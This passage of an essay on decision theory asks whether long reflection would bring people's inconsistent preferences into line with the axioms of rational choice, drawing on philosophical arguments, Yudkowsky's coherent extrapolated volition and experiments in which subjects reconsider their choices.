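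If Wicksteed was right, his principle is a problem for the argument. People would first deal with the conflicts that harmed them most, so the remaining conflicts would do little harm, and they would have less and less reason to continue. Wicksteed never claimed that people would eliminate all their inconsistencies.

### Ways to resolve a conflict

Conflicts that rest on a false belief are the easiest to resolve. The doctor prefers C to A because she expects more time with her family in the village. If she learns that the village doctor is on call five nights a week, she may come to prefer A to C. What she cares about stays the same, but she then ranks the jobs A, B, C, and her preferences no longer form a circle.

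She can also ask why she wants something. Rizzo and Whitman note that people want many things only as a means, so many preferences depend on beliefs about what leads to what. The doctor prefers B to C for the pay, but perhaps she wants the pay only to buy a house with a garden. If she can buy the same house in the village on the lower salary, she has no reason left to prefer B. She now ranks the jobs C, A, B.

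Neither method helps if she understands the facts and wants status, pay and family time for their own sake. She then has to decide how much of one is worth how much of another. Suppose she values the hospital's reputation at $50,000 a year, and compares two possible values for a weekly hour with her family:

| Job | Salary | Family hours a week | Value of reputation | Total at $4,000 an hour | Total at $6,000 an hour |
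|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, hospital | $200,000 | 10 | $50,000 | $290,000 | $310,000 |
| B, clinic | $260,000 | 10 | $0 | $300,000 | $320,000 |
| C, village | $180,000 | 25 | $0 | $280,000 | $330,000 |

At either rate her ranking is transitive, because each job has a single total and the totals can be put in order. But at $4,000 an hour she puts the clinic first and the village last, and at $6,000 she puts the village first and the hospital last. The village overtakes the clinic at about $5,333. Exchange rates are the most powerful of these methods, but they also depend most on something she may be unable to find by reflecting. SuperReasoner knew everything about cake and fruit but had no formula for weighing pleasure against health, and the doctor has none for weighing an hour with her children against a salary. She can choose a rate, but then her coherence comes from the choice. She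 would also still need a way to choose between gambles over the jobs, which these totals don't provide.

If the doctor can't find a rate, she may look for a compromise. Ainslie's policy of waiting was one such compromise. He described personal resolutions as agreements between a person's present and future selves, in which each gives up a little because the others do. Glen Whitman argued in 2006 that a person can strike similar bargains between parts of herself that value different things. She might budget for treats, set times for indulgence, or promise herself a reward. The doctor might work at the clinic for five years, save what she can, and then move to the village.

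A bargain between motives can end the conflict and still violate the axioms. Suppose the doctor thinks it fairest to toss a coin between A and C, and prefers the toss to either job. If she likes C at least as much as A, independence rules this out, because a lottery between the two can't be better than C. Similarly, a person who won't use her holiday budget to pay an urgent bill values a dollar differently depending on which budget it belongs to. So premise 3 can be true in the sense that matters to most people, who want to stop feeling torn, even if their choices come no closer to those of a rational agent.

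A person can also bind her future self. The doctor might sign a five-year contract with the village practice and agree to pay $50,000 if she leaves early, so that she stays when the hospital calls in the second year. But, like Ulysses, she has controlled her actions and not her desires. Frankfurt separates the two in his example of a physician who treats addicts and wants to feel a desire for their drug, so that he can understand them better, but who arranges things so that he could never act on it. The contract may still help the doctor indirectly, if it gives her time to learn what the village is like or how much she minds the loss of status.

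### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

Richard Brandt proposed a more systematic method in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He called a desire rational if it would survive cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly and vividly brings relevant information to mind at moments when it could affect the desire. She considers only facts and logic, and nobody tells her what she ought to want. As Velleman (1988) explains, Brandt counts information as relevant, roughly, if the science and public evidence of her day support it and thinking about it would affect what she wants.

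The therapy is supposed to work on desires that people acquired through accidents of upbringing. Suppose the doctor's father praised her only when she came top of the class, and she has associated rank with affection ever since. Each time she feels drawn to the hospital, she pictures how little her friends and children care where she works. After some months the attraction may fade, along with her preference for A over B.

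The method might also help with conflicts between the present and the future. *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a critical discussion of his theory, gives the example of a 20-year-old who knows that at 60 she will be terrified of dying of lung cancer. The fear is too far off to worry her much now, but if facts and logic could extinguish her desire to start smoking, she would be better off at 60.

*Brandt's Instrumentalism* also objects that Brandt confuses a psychological process with a rational one. It argues that a person who undoes an old association is being reconditioned, not deliberating, so the test separates healthy desires from unhealthy ones rather than rational from irrational ones. A more serious problem for the argument about convergence is that Brandt tests desires one at a time. The doctor's wish for a good income and her wish to be at home may both survive any number of facts and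 still conflict just as much. The therapy would leave her with fewer desires, but it offers no way to reconcile those that remain.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known long-horizon version of the argument comes from a proposal about artificial intelligence. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) asked what goal programmers should give an extremely powerful machine when their own moral views might be badly wrong. He suggested that the machine should first predict what humanity would wish for if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they hope to be, and had grown up together for longer. It should then act on the wishes that converge.

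Yudkowsky starts with a simple case in which Fred wants a diamond and chooses box A, but the diamond is in box B. In one sense Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls what he wants in this sense his volition. In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve. He says he is doing it to protect other people, but his real motive is hatred, which he believes is never a good reason to kill. If he hated Steve less, the plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.

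To extrapolate a person's volition fully, the machine would model her mind in detail and estimate what she would think after gaining new knowledge, reflecting for a year or growing up for another fifty. It would also have to predict how people would influence one another. Yudkowsky names three things that could go wrong:

- Spread: the machine can't predict what the person would want, or can predict only that she might want any of several things.
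- Muddle: her wishes contradict one another. For example, she doesn't want a banana if she gets one, and complains if she doesn't.
- Distance: her extrapolated wishes are so far from her present ones that she would find them hard or impossible to understand.

The doctor's circle is a case of muddle.

Yudkowsky gives several reasons to expect people's wishes to fit together better after extrapolation. Some disagreements come from different guesses about facts, and would disappear if people knew more. Others come from poor solutions to problems, which people would improve if they thought faster. Still others come from impulses that would matter less if people were more as they wished to be. He adds that hatreds tend to cancel out, since each side in a feud hates the other, while the wishes of people who love everyone add up.

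These reasons mostly concern a different question from the doctor's. By "coherence" Yudkowsky means what this report calls agreement, where many people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree, are clear, and are not strongly opposed by others. More knowledge and faster thinking might also reduce one person's muddle, but he does not argue that her preferences would come to satisfy the axioms. On settling, he says that a person can ask what her wiser self would count as wisdom, then put the question to that wiser self, and that such a series can reach a steady state. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a short later summary, likewise describes a machine that repeats its prediction and looks for the desires that converge. Neither source shows that the series must reach a steady state.

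Yudkowsky also says that a person's wish to be better may make her future harder to predict, because many later choices depend on what kind of person she decides to become. He allows that different starting definitions of volition might lead to different endpoints, each the best by its own standard, and he accepts this as long as people would enjoy living with the result. But then the job the doctor's reflective self would choose could depend on which definition she started from.

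Humanity may want nothing coherent, and in that case Yudkowsky does not want the machine to impose coherence. If people's wishes depend on decisions they haven't yet made, the machine should leave their options open. If muddle and spread are too great, it should leave the problem to a programmer, suspend itself or shut down safely rather than guess. He would let it try again within narrow limits, by extrapolating further or by taking the steps in one other order, but after that the attempt should fail visibly. These precautions make sense only if conflicts might outlast the reflection, so the best-known proposal for long reflection does not take premise 4 for granted.

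### Whether people resolve conflicts faster than new ones arise

Premise 4 compares two rates, and none of the writers discussed here has measured either. Premises 1 to 3 support only the claim that people can resolve some of their conflicts. The conclusion also requires that they don't acquire new ones just as quickly, and the methods they use to resolve conflicts can create others. Suppose the doctor decides that a weekly hour with her family is worth $6,000 a year, and chooses the village. For years she has also spent three hours a week at a free clinic for homeless people, which she sees as a duty and has never thought of as something she could give up for money. By her new measure, those hours would be worth $18,000 a year if she spent them with her family, so she now has a conflict about whether to keep working at the clinic.

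She may resolve many of her conflicts early on and still never resolve them all. If she starts with 38 and each year resolves half of those she has and acquires 3 more, she will have 22 after one year, 14 after two, 10 after three and 8 after four. The number levels off at 6, where she resolves 3 a year and acquires 3. To get to zero, she would have to stop acquiring new conflicts, or acquire them ever more slowly.

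Rizzo and Whitman doubt that anyone would even find all the inconsistencies. A person with 20 beliefs would have to check 190 pairs and every larger group, since beliefs that are consistent in pairs may be inconsistent together. At one minute each, the pairs would take her about three hours, but all 1,048,555 groups, including the pairs, would take about two years without sleep. A twenty-first belief would add about two more years, so if she formed one new belief a year, she would never catch up.

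The axioms are less demanding in this respect. Transitivity concerns three options at a time, so the doctor could check a list of 20 jobs in 1,140 steps, which would take 19 hours at a minute each. But this would only identify the circles in her preferences, and she would still have to decide how to break each one.

She has little to guide her on that. Jonker, Cavalcante Siebert and Murukannaiah (2023) observe in *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems* that wide reflective equilibrium offers nothing close to an algorithm for moral decisions. Franklin and colleagues report that people facing a conflict in an unfamiliar case often resolve it differently depending on their circumstances, the people around them and how the issue is presented. Someone who resolves conflicts this way may well create new inconsistencies between her solutions. Rizzo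 and Whitman also cite the economist Ludwig Lachmann, who argued that new information keeps emerging in markets and upsetting their existing patterns, and they think the same applies within a person. In their view, her adjustments might eventually lead to something like an equilibrium, "or maybe not".

Some of these doubts no longer apply if reflection can go on indefinitely. Rizzo and Whitman mainly object that checking and correcting take more effort than they are worth. This is a good reason for an actual doctor to stop early, but a doctor in idealised reflection has unlimited time and can think without effort. She could then remove even the conflicts that do her almost no harm, provided that she still cared about consistency for its own sake. If her beliefs and motives stayed the same, she would also finish checking them eventually, however many groups there were.

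But they would not stay the same, because a longer life of reflection also brings more arguments, more experience and more chances for her values to drift. Extra time helps her only if it speeds up the resolution of conflicts more than their arrival, which is what premise 4 was supposed to establish. The appeal to extra time also makes the premise very hard to test, because a defender can say that a doctor still going round her circle after thirty years needed forty, and a critic can say that a doctor who has stopped may start again.

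## Whether reflective people would accept the axioms of rational choice

Suppose the doctor does resolve her conflicts faster than she acquires new ones, and reaches a reflective equilibrium in which her principles and judgments fit one another. But her choices will match those of a rational agent only if the axioms are among the principles she has kept. When an axiom conflicts with a judgment she is sure of, Goodman's procedure allows her to give up either one, so she could finish reflecting and still knowingly violate an axiom.

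### Whether reflective equilibrium defines rationality

Some philosophers would call such a person rational anyway, because they think reflective equilibrium determines what rationality is. L. Jonathan Cohen argued along these lines in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981), and Stich's *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* (1985) sets out Cohen's argument as follows. Philosophers find the correct principles of reasoning by collecting people's intuitions about particular inferences and looking for the simplest principles that fit most of them. Psychologists would have to systematise the same intuitions in the same way to describe people's underlying ability to reason. Both would arrive at the same principles, so the underlying ability can't fall short of the correct standard. People still make mistakes, but Cohen blames these on such things as inattention and poor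 memory. The mistakes don't show a flaw in the underlying ability, just as a fluent speaker's slips of the tongue don't show that she has learned the wrong grammar.

If Cohen is right, the doctor can't be wrong to reject an axiom that goes against most people's intuitions. But Stich and Nisbett (1980), in *Justification and the Psychology of Human Reasoning*, had already argued that people can be in reflective equilibrium and still reason badly. Many people who commit the gambler's fallacy, by betting on a number because it seems overdue, would also accept the rule behind it if asked. Henry Coppée, a philosophy professor whose own inferences fit the rule, even taught it in a logic textbook.

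Stich and Nisbett also describe experiments in which people judged a medical treatment from figures such as 581 recoveries among 664 treated patients and 287 among 328 untreated ones. The recovery rate is 87.5% in both groups, so the figures give no reason to think the treatment works. Many people concluded that it did because most of the treated patients recovered, and they were prepared to defend that reasoning as a general principle.

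A defender of reflective equilibrium can reply that these people haven't reflected enough. Stich and Nisbett agree that they could often talk someone out of the gambler's fallacy by asking how past throws of the dice could affect future ones. But they also made a few people doubt the correct view by arguing that a fair coin must come up heads about half the time, so extra tails must follow a long run of heads. They stopped before converting anyone, for moral reasons, and concluded that further reflection could lead the same person to different results.

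A few wavering students are weak evidence for that conclusion, and with more time they could have found the flaw in the argument. After ten heads in a row, another 10,000 tosses would bring the expected share of heads down to 50.05% without any extra tails, because the later tosses far outnumber the first ten. So idealised reflection may well correct mistakes about probability. It is less clear that it would correct a preference, because no similar calculation shows which preference is mistaken.

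Stich replied to Cohen that people may differ in how they reason as much as they do in the languages they speak. If so, Cohen's method produces many sets of norms, and he has to say which is correct. Stich rejects both the idea that each person's own norms are right for her and the idea that the majority's are right for everyone. He and Nisbett considered deferring to experts, but someone who thinks the experts are wrong is not contradicting herself. They concluded that to call a rule justified is to say that it fits the reflective practice of whichever people the speaker thinks appropriate. Stich later argued in *Reflective Equilibrium, Analytic Epistemology and the Problem of Cognitive Diversity* that reflective equilibrium gives us no basis for choosing between ways of thinking. Deferring to experts would not help the doctor much anyway, because decision theorists disagree about the axioms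 too.

### Gilboa's test of embarrassment

In *Rationality and the Bayesian Paradigm*, the decision theorist Itzhak Gilboa (2014) calls a choice irrational for someone if she feels uneasy or embarrassed when she hears it analysed. The analysis must contain no new facts and be something she could have worked out when she chose. People often choose differently when the same options are worded differently, and Gilboa reports that none of his students who did this tried to defend it. By contrast, hardly anyone is embarrassed about playing chess imperfectly. Mathematicians have known since 1913 that either one side can force a win or both can force at least a draw, but nobody has worked out which.

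Gilboa wants the test to help theorists decide what to do when people violate an axiom. If people regret the violation, it makes sense to teach them the axiom. If they understand the violation but aren't bothered by it, they will probably go on choosing as before, and theorists should look for a better theory.

Suppose two people make the same choices and hear the same explanation, but only one of them understands it and is embarrassed. Under the test, her choices were irrational and the other person's were rational. Gilboa accepts this odd consequence. Idealised reflection would remove it, since everyone would understand the analysis, but the result would still depend on temperament and upbringing. Gilboa (2010) writes in *Questions in Decision Theory* that people often consider transitivity more basic than independence, but that only evidence can show whether they would stand by it, and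 that the answer may vary with education, profession and culture.

### Independence

The economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known challenge to independence. One ticket out of 100 will be drawn at random, and a person has to choose between Gambles 1 and 2, and then between Gambles 3 and 4:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
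| Gamble 2 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| Gamble 3 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

According to *The Allais paradox*, many people prefer Gamble 1, a certain $1 million, to Gamble 2. But when they will probably win nothing either way, they prefer Gamble 4, a 10% chance of $5 million, to Gamble 3, an 11% chance of $1 million.

No utility function fits both preferences. Someone who maximises expected utility prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 only if

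0.11·u($1m) > 0.10·u($5m) + 0.01·u($0)

and she prefers Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 only if the left side is smaller than the right. Being cautious about money does not help, because the contradiction arises whatever utilities she gives to the three prizes.

Leonard Savage, whose axioms for choice under uncertainty include a version of independence, made the same choices when he first saw the problem, with prizes half as large. He then laid the gambles out by ticket. Within each pair, tickets 12–100 pay the same under both gambles, so he set them aside. With the other eleven tickets, both pairs offer the same choice, between a sure prize and ten chances in eleven of a prize five times as big. Savage preferred the sure prize, so he kept Gamble 1 and switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. He wrote in 1954 that he had corrected an error, though he still felt drawn to his original choices.

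Savage's original choices would have failed Gilboa's test, and his change of mind shows that reflection can bring someone into line with an axiom. But a bolder person might consider the same eleven tickets and prefer the ten chances of the bigger prize. She would keep Gamble 4 and switch from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, which also satisfies independence, because the axiom requires only that the two choices match. Allais thought that if careful people who understood the gambles kept making the original choices, the axiom was at fault.

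The philosopher Lara Buchak has given those choices their most developed defence. Buchak (2012), in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, argues that expected utility theory wrongly forbids people to care about features of a gamble as a whole, such as the worst result it could bring. A review of her later book *Risk and Rationality* gives the formula she proposes:

REU = Σ r(Pᵢ)·(u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁))

The results x₁, x₂ and so on are ordered from worst to best, and Pᵢ is the probability of getting xᵢ or something better. The sum starts with the utility of the worst result and adds the gain in utility from each result to the next, weighted by r(Pᵢ). The function r describes how much weight the person gives to a chance of improvement. If r(P) = P, the formula gives ordinary expected utility.

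Suppose a cautious woman has r(P) = P² and assigns utilities of 0, 1 and 2 to $0, $1 million and $5 million. Gamble 1, the certain $1 million, is worth 1 to her. Gamble 2 is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × 1, or 0.9901, so she chooses Gamble 1. Gamble 3 is worth 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121, and Gamble 4 is worth 0.1² × 2 = 0.02, so she chooses Gamble 4, the chance of $5 million. She follows the same rule in both choices and can explain it, so she need not feel embarrassed.

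The best reply to Buchak is that this woman's preferences are inconsistent over time. Suppose she has chosen Gamble 1, and then learns that the winning ticket is one of the first eleven. Her million is still certain, but ten chances in eleven of $5 million are now worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, so she wants to swap to Gamble 2. If she had learned instead that the ticket was between 12 and 100, it would have made no difference which gamble she held. She therefore prefers Gamble 1 before the draw, although she knows that she would no longer prefer it after learning which group the ticket is in. She could commit herself in advance to keeping Gamble 1, but a rational agent's preferences have to be consistent over time.

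Other critics object to the theory's treatment of chance. The paper *Rational risk‐aversion* (2024) defends the principle that if a person is indifferent between two options, she should also be indifferent to letting a coin decide between them. The cautious woman violates this principle. She is indifferent between a coin toss for $1 million and a sure prize with utility 0.25, because she values both at 0.25. But if a second coin decides which of them she gets, she values the whole arrangement at only 0.1875 and would pay to avoid it. The paper also finds expected utility theory too restrictive, so its criticism of Buchak does not defend independence.

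Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg raise a different difficulty, which is that a million dollars is not a final outcome, since the winner may fall ill or lose the money. Once we include such risks, they argue, Gamble 1 is no longer certain to end well, and Buchak's theory needs implausible assumptions to explain why people prefer it. Buchak responds in *Replies to Commentators* (2017), and the dispute continues. A person who had thought about the dispute for a very long time could plausibly agree with either side.

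### Completeness

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argued that some options are neither better nor worse than each other, nor equally good. One of his examples is a choice between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. If the two careers were equally good, any small improvement to one should make it the better choice, but a slightly higher salary often would not make the legal career better.

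The doctor could be in this position. When she valued a weekly hour with her family at $4,000 a year, the clinic came out $20,000 ahead of the village, but at $6,000 the village came out ahead. Suppose that after long reflection she thinks both rates are reasonable and can find no reason to settle on one. If the village practice raises its offer by $1,000, she prefers the new offer to the old one, but she still has no preference between the village and the clinic, because the village remains behind at the lower rate and ahead at the higher. She was therefore not indifferent between the original offers, since the extra $1,000 would then have made her prefer the village.

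Ruth Chang holds that such options are still comparable, and calls them "on a par". In a 2002 paper, she compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Mozart was clearly more creative than a very bad sculptor. We can imagine a series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, that ends with Michelangelo. A slight improvement can't turn someone comparable with Mozart into someone who isn't, so Michelangelo must be comparable too. Yet he seems neither more nor less creative than Mozart, nor exactly as creative. Chang's "on a par" is therefore a fourth relation, while the completeness axiom allows only better, worse and equally good.

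Broome gives the strongest reply, suggesting that "better than" is merely vague in these cases. It may be unclear whether a man with thinning hair is bald, although he must be either bald or not. Similarly, it may be unclear whether the village is better than the clinic, although every precise meaning of "better" gives an answer. This saves the axiom only in a sense, because the doctor can accept that each exchange rate would give her a complete ranking and still have no reason to adopt any particular one.

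It is also unclear whether the doctor would gain by having a preference between every pair of options. Ross (2020), in *Sacha Bourgeois-Gironde, The Mind Under the Axioms*, observes that an investment manager can see at once that a cycle in her valuations needs fixing. It is much less clear why she should think she is letting her clients down because she has no preference between some options. The doctor's one risk is that she might swap the improved village offer for the clinic, then the clinic for the original village offer, and so lose $1,000. But she can avoid this by remembering what she has already turned down.

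A person who rejects completeness and keeps the other axioms is not a rational agent in the full sense, but economists can still describe her preferences mathematically. They use several utility functions instead of one, and say that she prefers an option only when all of them rank it higher. Ross traces this approach to Robert Aumann's 1962 work. An observer would have trouble telling her from someone who is indifferent, since both might pick either option. Ross describes an experimental design that lets people pay to postpone the choice. An indifferent person has no reason to pay, but someone who cannot rank the options might.

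### Transitivity and continuity

Cyclic preferences are harder to accept than incomplete ones. In the 1990s, though, Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin described cases in which each preference in a cycle seems right even after careful thought. Suppose a very long-lived woman has to choose between a year of torture and two years of slightly less intense pain. Most people would say the two years are worse. Doubling the time again to four years, with slightly milder pain, seems worse still, and so on. If twenty such steps take her from torture to a mild itch, the itch lasts 2²⁰ years, or a little over a million. By transitivity, the itch is worse than the torture, but many people are sure that no length of mild itching could be worse than a year of torture.

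Temkin's explanation is that different things matter in different comparisons. When two pains are about equally intense, their length matters a great deal, but when one is much more intense than the other, intensity does. The doctor compared her jobs in a similar way.

A defender of transitivity can answer that one of the steps must be mistaken, and can offer a measure of badness to show how. Number the intensities from 21 for torture down to 1 for the itch, and let

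badness = intensity × t/(t + 1)

where t is the length in years. Extra time then adds less and less. A year of torture scores 10.5, and the million-year itch scores almost exactly 1. The first three steps make things worse, the fourth makes no difference, and every later step makes them better. Each pair of pains now has a definite order, and there is no cycle.

The measure implies that thirty-two years of pain at intensity 16 are less bad than sixteen years at intensity 17, which Temkin and Rachels would find very hard to believe. Other defenders of transitivity accept all the steps and conclude that the itch is worse, arguing that nobody can properly imagine a million years of anything. Still others insist that transitivity is part of what "better" means. All these responses require a reflective person to give up or reinterpret something she was confident about. Most people would probably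 do so rather than accept the cycle, especially once they had seen how a trader can exploit a customer whose preferences are cyclic. But different people could give up different judgments and so arrive at different rankings.

Continuity is easier to defend. The doctor violated it when she put family strictly first. But she probably drives across town for dinner with her colleagues, and so accepts, for a small pleasure, a tiny risk of an accident that would deprive her of years with her children. Once she notices this, she has reason, by her own judgment, to doubt her rule.

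### Incoherence that may need no repair

Some writers doubt that people need to make their preferences consistent. Kim's *The Locality and Globality of Instrumental Rationality* describes an experiment in which most students preferred a job paying $36,500 with 5 days' holiday to one paying $31,500 with 15 days. When the students were later asked what salary would make a job with 5 days' holiday as good as the lower-paid one, most named more than $36,500, which implies that they preferred the lower-paid job.

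Kim takes such results to mean that people often construct their preferences for the decision at hand. He accepts that a person's preferences should be coherent within a single decision. But to make them coherent across all possible decisions, she would have to consider every way the world might be, down to the position of each particle. No human can do that, so Kim thinks the demand does not apply to us. He compares it to asking people to rank dog whistles by how startling they sound and insisting that the ranking be transitive.

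Those who believe in idealised reflection set aside the limits on how much of the world a person can grasp. But an agent who could grasp complete descriptions of the world would have a very different mind from the doctor's, and it is not obvious that the doctor should act on that agent's preferences.

Rizzo and Whitman deny that inconsistency is in itself a sign of irrationality. They think rationality lies in how a person responds to her inconsistencies, which may include leaving them alone. They quote the economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, who advised people in 1889 to be exact about important things and to value everyday trifles only roughly. A person who took his advice would lose very little, even though her choices about small things would remain inconsistent all her life.

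Sugden (2006) argues in *Taking Unconsidered Preferences Seriously* that economists can respect people's actual preferences even when they are incoherent and unstable. In related work, he proposes that economists should value people's opportunities to get whatever they turn out to want. On this view, if the doctor wants the village job on Monday and the hospital job on Friday, it is good for her to have both open. But this is a theory of how economists should treat her, and she still has to decide which contract to sign.

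A person may also value a conflict for its own sake. The doctor might feel torn between her patients and her children and think that she should, because she believes she would become a colder person if she stopped feeling the pull of either. She would then reject the premise that an unresolved conflict leaves her worse off by her own standards, and reflection might strengthen her view. Her choices could still satisfy every axiom, since she could rank the village first, take the job, and go on feeling the pull of the hospital. Feeling torn can violate an axiom only if it affects her preferences, for example if she kept changing jobs to avoid favoring either side.

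### What coherence leaves open

Even a person who accepts every axiom may hold views that look mad. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath, in *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010), imagine someone who is calm, well informed and certain that everyone is morally required to kill at random now and then. He adjusts his principles to fit this judgment and reaches reflective equilibrium. Kelly and McGrath conclude that equilibrium does not make a view reasonable, and that it matters whether the person's starting judgments were reasonable. Wider reflection would confront him with strong objections, but his certainty about killing could survive them if he gives up only what he holds least firmly, as under DePaul's conservative method.

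McPherson, in *The methodological irrelevance of reflective equilibrium*, points out that Rawls himself used his method only to describe people's moral outlooks, and explicitly set aside the question of which outlook is correct. On this understanding, the random killer has only learned what he thinks.

Sharon Street (2009) accepts a more radical conclusion, that a Caligula who wants above all to make others suffer, and whose other attitudes fit this aim perfectly, would have reason to torture people. She calls such characters ideally coherent eccentrics. In her view, a person's reasons depend on what follows from that person's own values. Street thinks we resist this conclusion partly because we picture a human being, whose other attachments would conflict with his cruelty; a creature without such attachments would be very unlike us.

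Her title refers to a man Derek Parfit invented, who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. On Monday he chooses agony the next day over a slight ache on Wednesday. As Parfit describes him, he minds pain in the ordinary way once Tuesday comes, so he then wishes he had chosen the ache, and his preferences are inconsistent over time. To be a rational agent, he would have to stand by his choice on Tuesday, even during the agony. If he did, the axioms would give him no reason to change his mind.

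## What people do when shown their own inconsistent choices

Gilboa thought that only evidence could show whether people would stand by an axiom once they understood it. Psychologists and economists have collected such evidence since the 1960s. In most of their experiments, people choose between gambles, learn that some of their choices conflict with each other or with an axiom, and can then choose again. Their second choice is a reconsidered choice.

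### The first experiments

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, trace this work to Kenneth MacCrimmon (1968). He asked business executives to make choices that tested five postulates of decision theory, and had them read arguments for and against the postulates. He then discussed the postulates with them for about half an hour and let them revise their choices. Most of the choices agreed with the postulates, either from the start or after the discussion. But several later researchers worried that MacCrimmon had unintentionally steered the executives, since they may have guessed which answers he preferred.

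Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky (1974) used written arguments instead of conversation. They gave 29 people a version of Allais's problem, then an argument against the choice each had made. People who had violated independence read a case for obeying it, and people who had obeyed it read Allais's case for violating it. When they chose again, violating independence was still the most common pattern. In a second experiment, people read both arguments before choosing. They rated the argument against independence as more convincing, but most of them obeyed independence in the Allais problem. People's opinions of an argument for an axiom may therefore be a poor guide to whether they will obey it.

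The conversation may not be the only reason the two studies reached different conclusions. MacCrimmon's result covers five postulates together, while Slovic and Tversky tested only independence. In later experiments, people were less willing to follow independence than transitivity. Tversky had also found in 1969 that students who made cyclic choices endorsed transitivity when he pointed out the cycles. Slovic and Tversky also had very few subjects, and the prizes were imaginary.

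### Reconsidering retirement plans

Benjamin and colleagues ran a much larger experiment with 596 students at Cornell University, whose average age was 21. They invited 275 of the students back, and 237 returned two to four weeks later. The students made hypothetical choices about investing for retirement, and received $40.25 a visit whatever they chose.

Each student imagined choosing at age 35 between a safe investment, A, and a risky one, B. In one version, A pays $100,000 a year in retirement. B has an even chance of doing well or badly by age 50, when the student chooses again. If B has done badly, the choice is between C, a certain $72,000 a year, and D, an even chance of $108,000 or $52,000. If B has done well, the choice is between E, a certain $150,000, and F, an even chance of $225,000 or $108,000.

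The students saw these choices in seven formats. For example, they compared the plan "B, then D or E" with the plan "B, then D or F" as a pair of two-stage lotteries. Elsewhere they saw the same plans with the stages combined:

| Plan | $225,000 | $150,000 | $108,000 | $52,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, then D or E | 0% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| B, then D or F | 25% | 0% | 50% | 25% |

Someone who maximises expected utility makes the same choice in both formats, but the 237 students gave conflicting answers in 26.1% of such comparisons. Benjamin and colleagues split independence into six simple axioms, each of which requires the same choice in two formats. Together with transitivity, completeness and continuity, these six imply expected utility theory. The experiment did not test completeness or continuity, so it doesn't show whether people like the doctor, who might find two jobs on a par,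 would come to rank them.

After the students had made all their choices, a computer program showed them each pair of conflicting answers and asked whether the two situations were different enough to justify different choices. A student could keep both answers, change one, or change both. If her choices formed a cycle, the program invited her to rank the options, but she could tick a box to refuse. Each visit included two rounds on conflicting answers and two on cycles, so the students who returned went through eight rounds. The program also asked about some pairs of answers that were already consistent.

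Among the students who returned for a second visit, inconsistencies fell from 22.4% of those possible at the start of the first visit to 8.4% by the end of the second. Benjamin and colleagues counted cycles separately, and these fell from 38.1% of those possible to 5.3%. The median student began with 6 inconsistencies out of a possible 19 and finished with 1. About a third of the students finished with none, but 14.9% still had more than five.

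When the program showed students a conflict between their answers, they made the answers consistent 46.0% of the time, but when asked about answers that were already consistent, they changed them only 1.9% of the time. If they had changed answers at random, they would have created new conflicts while removing old ones, and the total number of conflicts would probably not have fallen.

They were even more willing to remove cycles, and did so 72.9% of the time. Yet when Benjamin and colleagues asked them about a game-show winner whose preferences among three prizes form a cycle, just over half at each visit said they could imagine feeling that way about some choices.

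Students who changed an answer usually said they had made a mistake at first (45.7%) or that answering the questions had changed what they wanted (38.4%). Benjamin and colleagues count both replies as support for the axioms. They may be right, but the second reply seems to fit better with the view that reflection constructs preferences than with the view that it reveals what people wanted all along.

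Reconsideration did not reduce violations of one axiom, which requires a person to choose between C and D in the same way whether or not she gave up A to get there. Students violated it in 13.9% of possible cases at the start and 14.2% at the end. Benjamin and colleagues suspected that students used the $100,000 they had given up as a reference point for judging the remaining options. But their model of this effect predicted that students would take more risks after giving up A, and about as many became more cautious as became bolder.

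A defender of the axioms could follow Broome and count the disappointment of having turned down a guaranteed $100,000 as part of the outcome, and then the two choices do not conflict. If the disappointment is not counted, some people may reject this axiom on reflection, though the experiment suggests they are a minority.

### Choosing the axioms first

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked people which axioms they wanted to follow before showing them any conflict between those axioms and their choices. Their 110 subjects, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, spent about an hour on the experiment and earned about $14 each.

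The subjects saw each axiom as a rule about coloured circles, which stood for unknown lotteries with prizes of up to $30. They could let the rule determine their choice or choose for themselves. For example, suppose a subject accepted transitivity and the experimenters drew that question for payment. She would choose between A and B, then between B and C. If she picked A and then B, the rule would select A over C, and she would play A for real money. If she had turned the rule down, she would choose between A and C herself. A subject who expected to disagree with the rule in some cases therefore had a reason to turn it down, unless she wanted to avoid the effort of choosing.

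Between 82% and 90% of subjects accepted each axiom. Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each one, such as a rule that chooses C over A for someone who prefers A to B and B to C. Only 11% accepted these, so most subjects were not just agreeing to any rule they saw.

The subjects then made 33 choices between lotteries, and those who had accepted an axiom violated it about as often as those who had not (30% of the time against 24%). Nielsen and Rehbeck showed them each conflict between their choices and an axiom they had accepted. They could change their choices, drop the axiom, do both, or leave everything alone:

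| Axiom | Accepted it | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the axiom | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance: take the lottery that offers the better chances of higher prizes | 90% | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| Consistency: choose the same way when a pair comes up again | 85% | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 83% | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Irrelevant alternatives: keep a choice when a rejected option disappears | 83% | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
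| Independence | 83% | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Branch independence: keep a choice when a part that both lotteries share changes | 82% | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |

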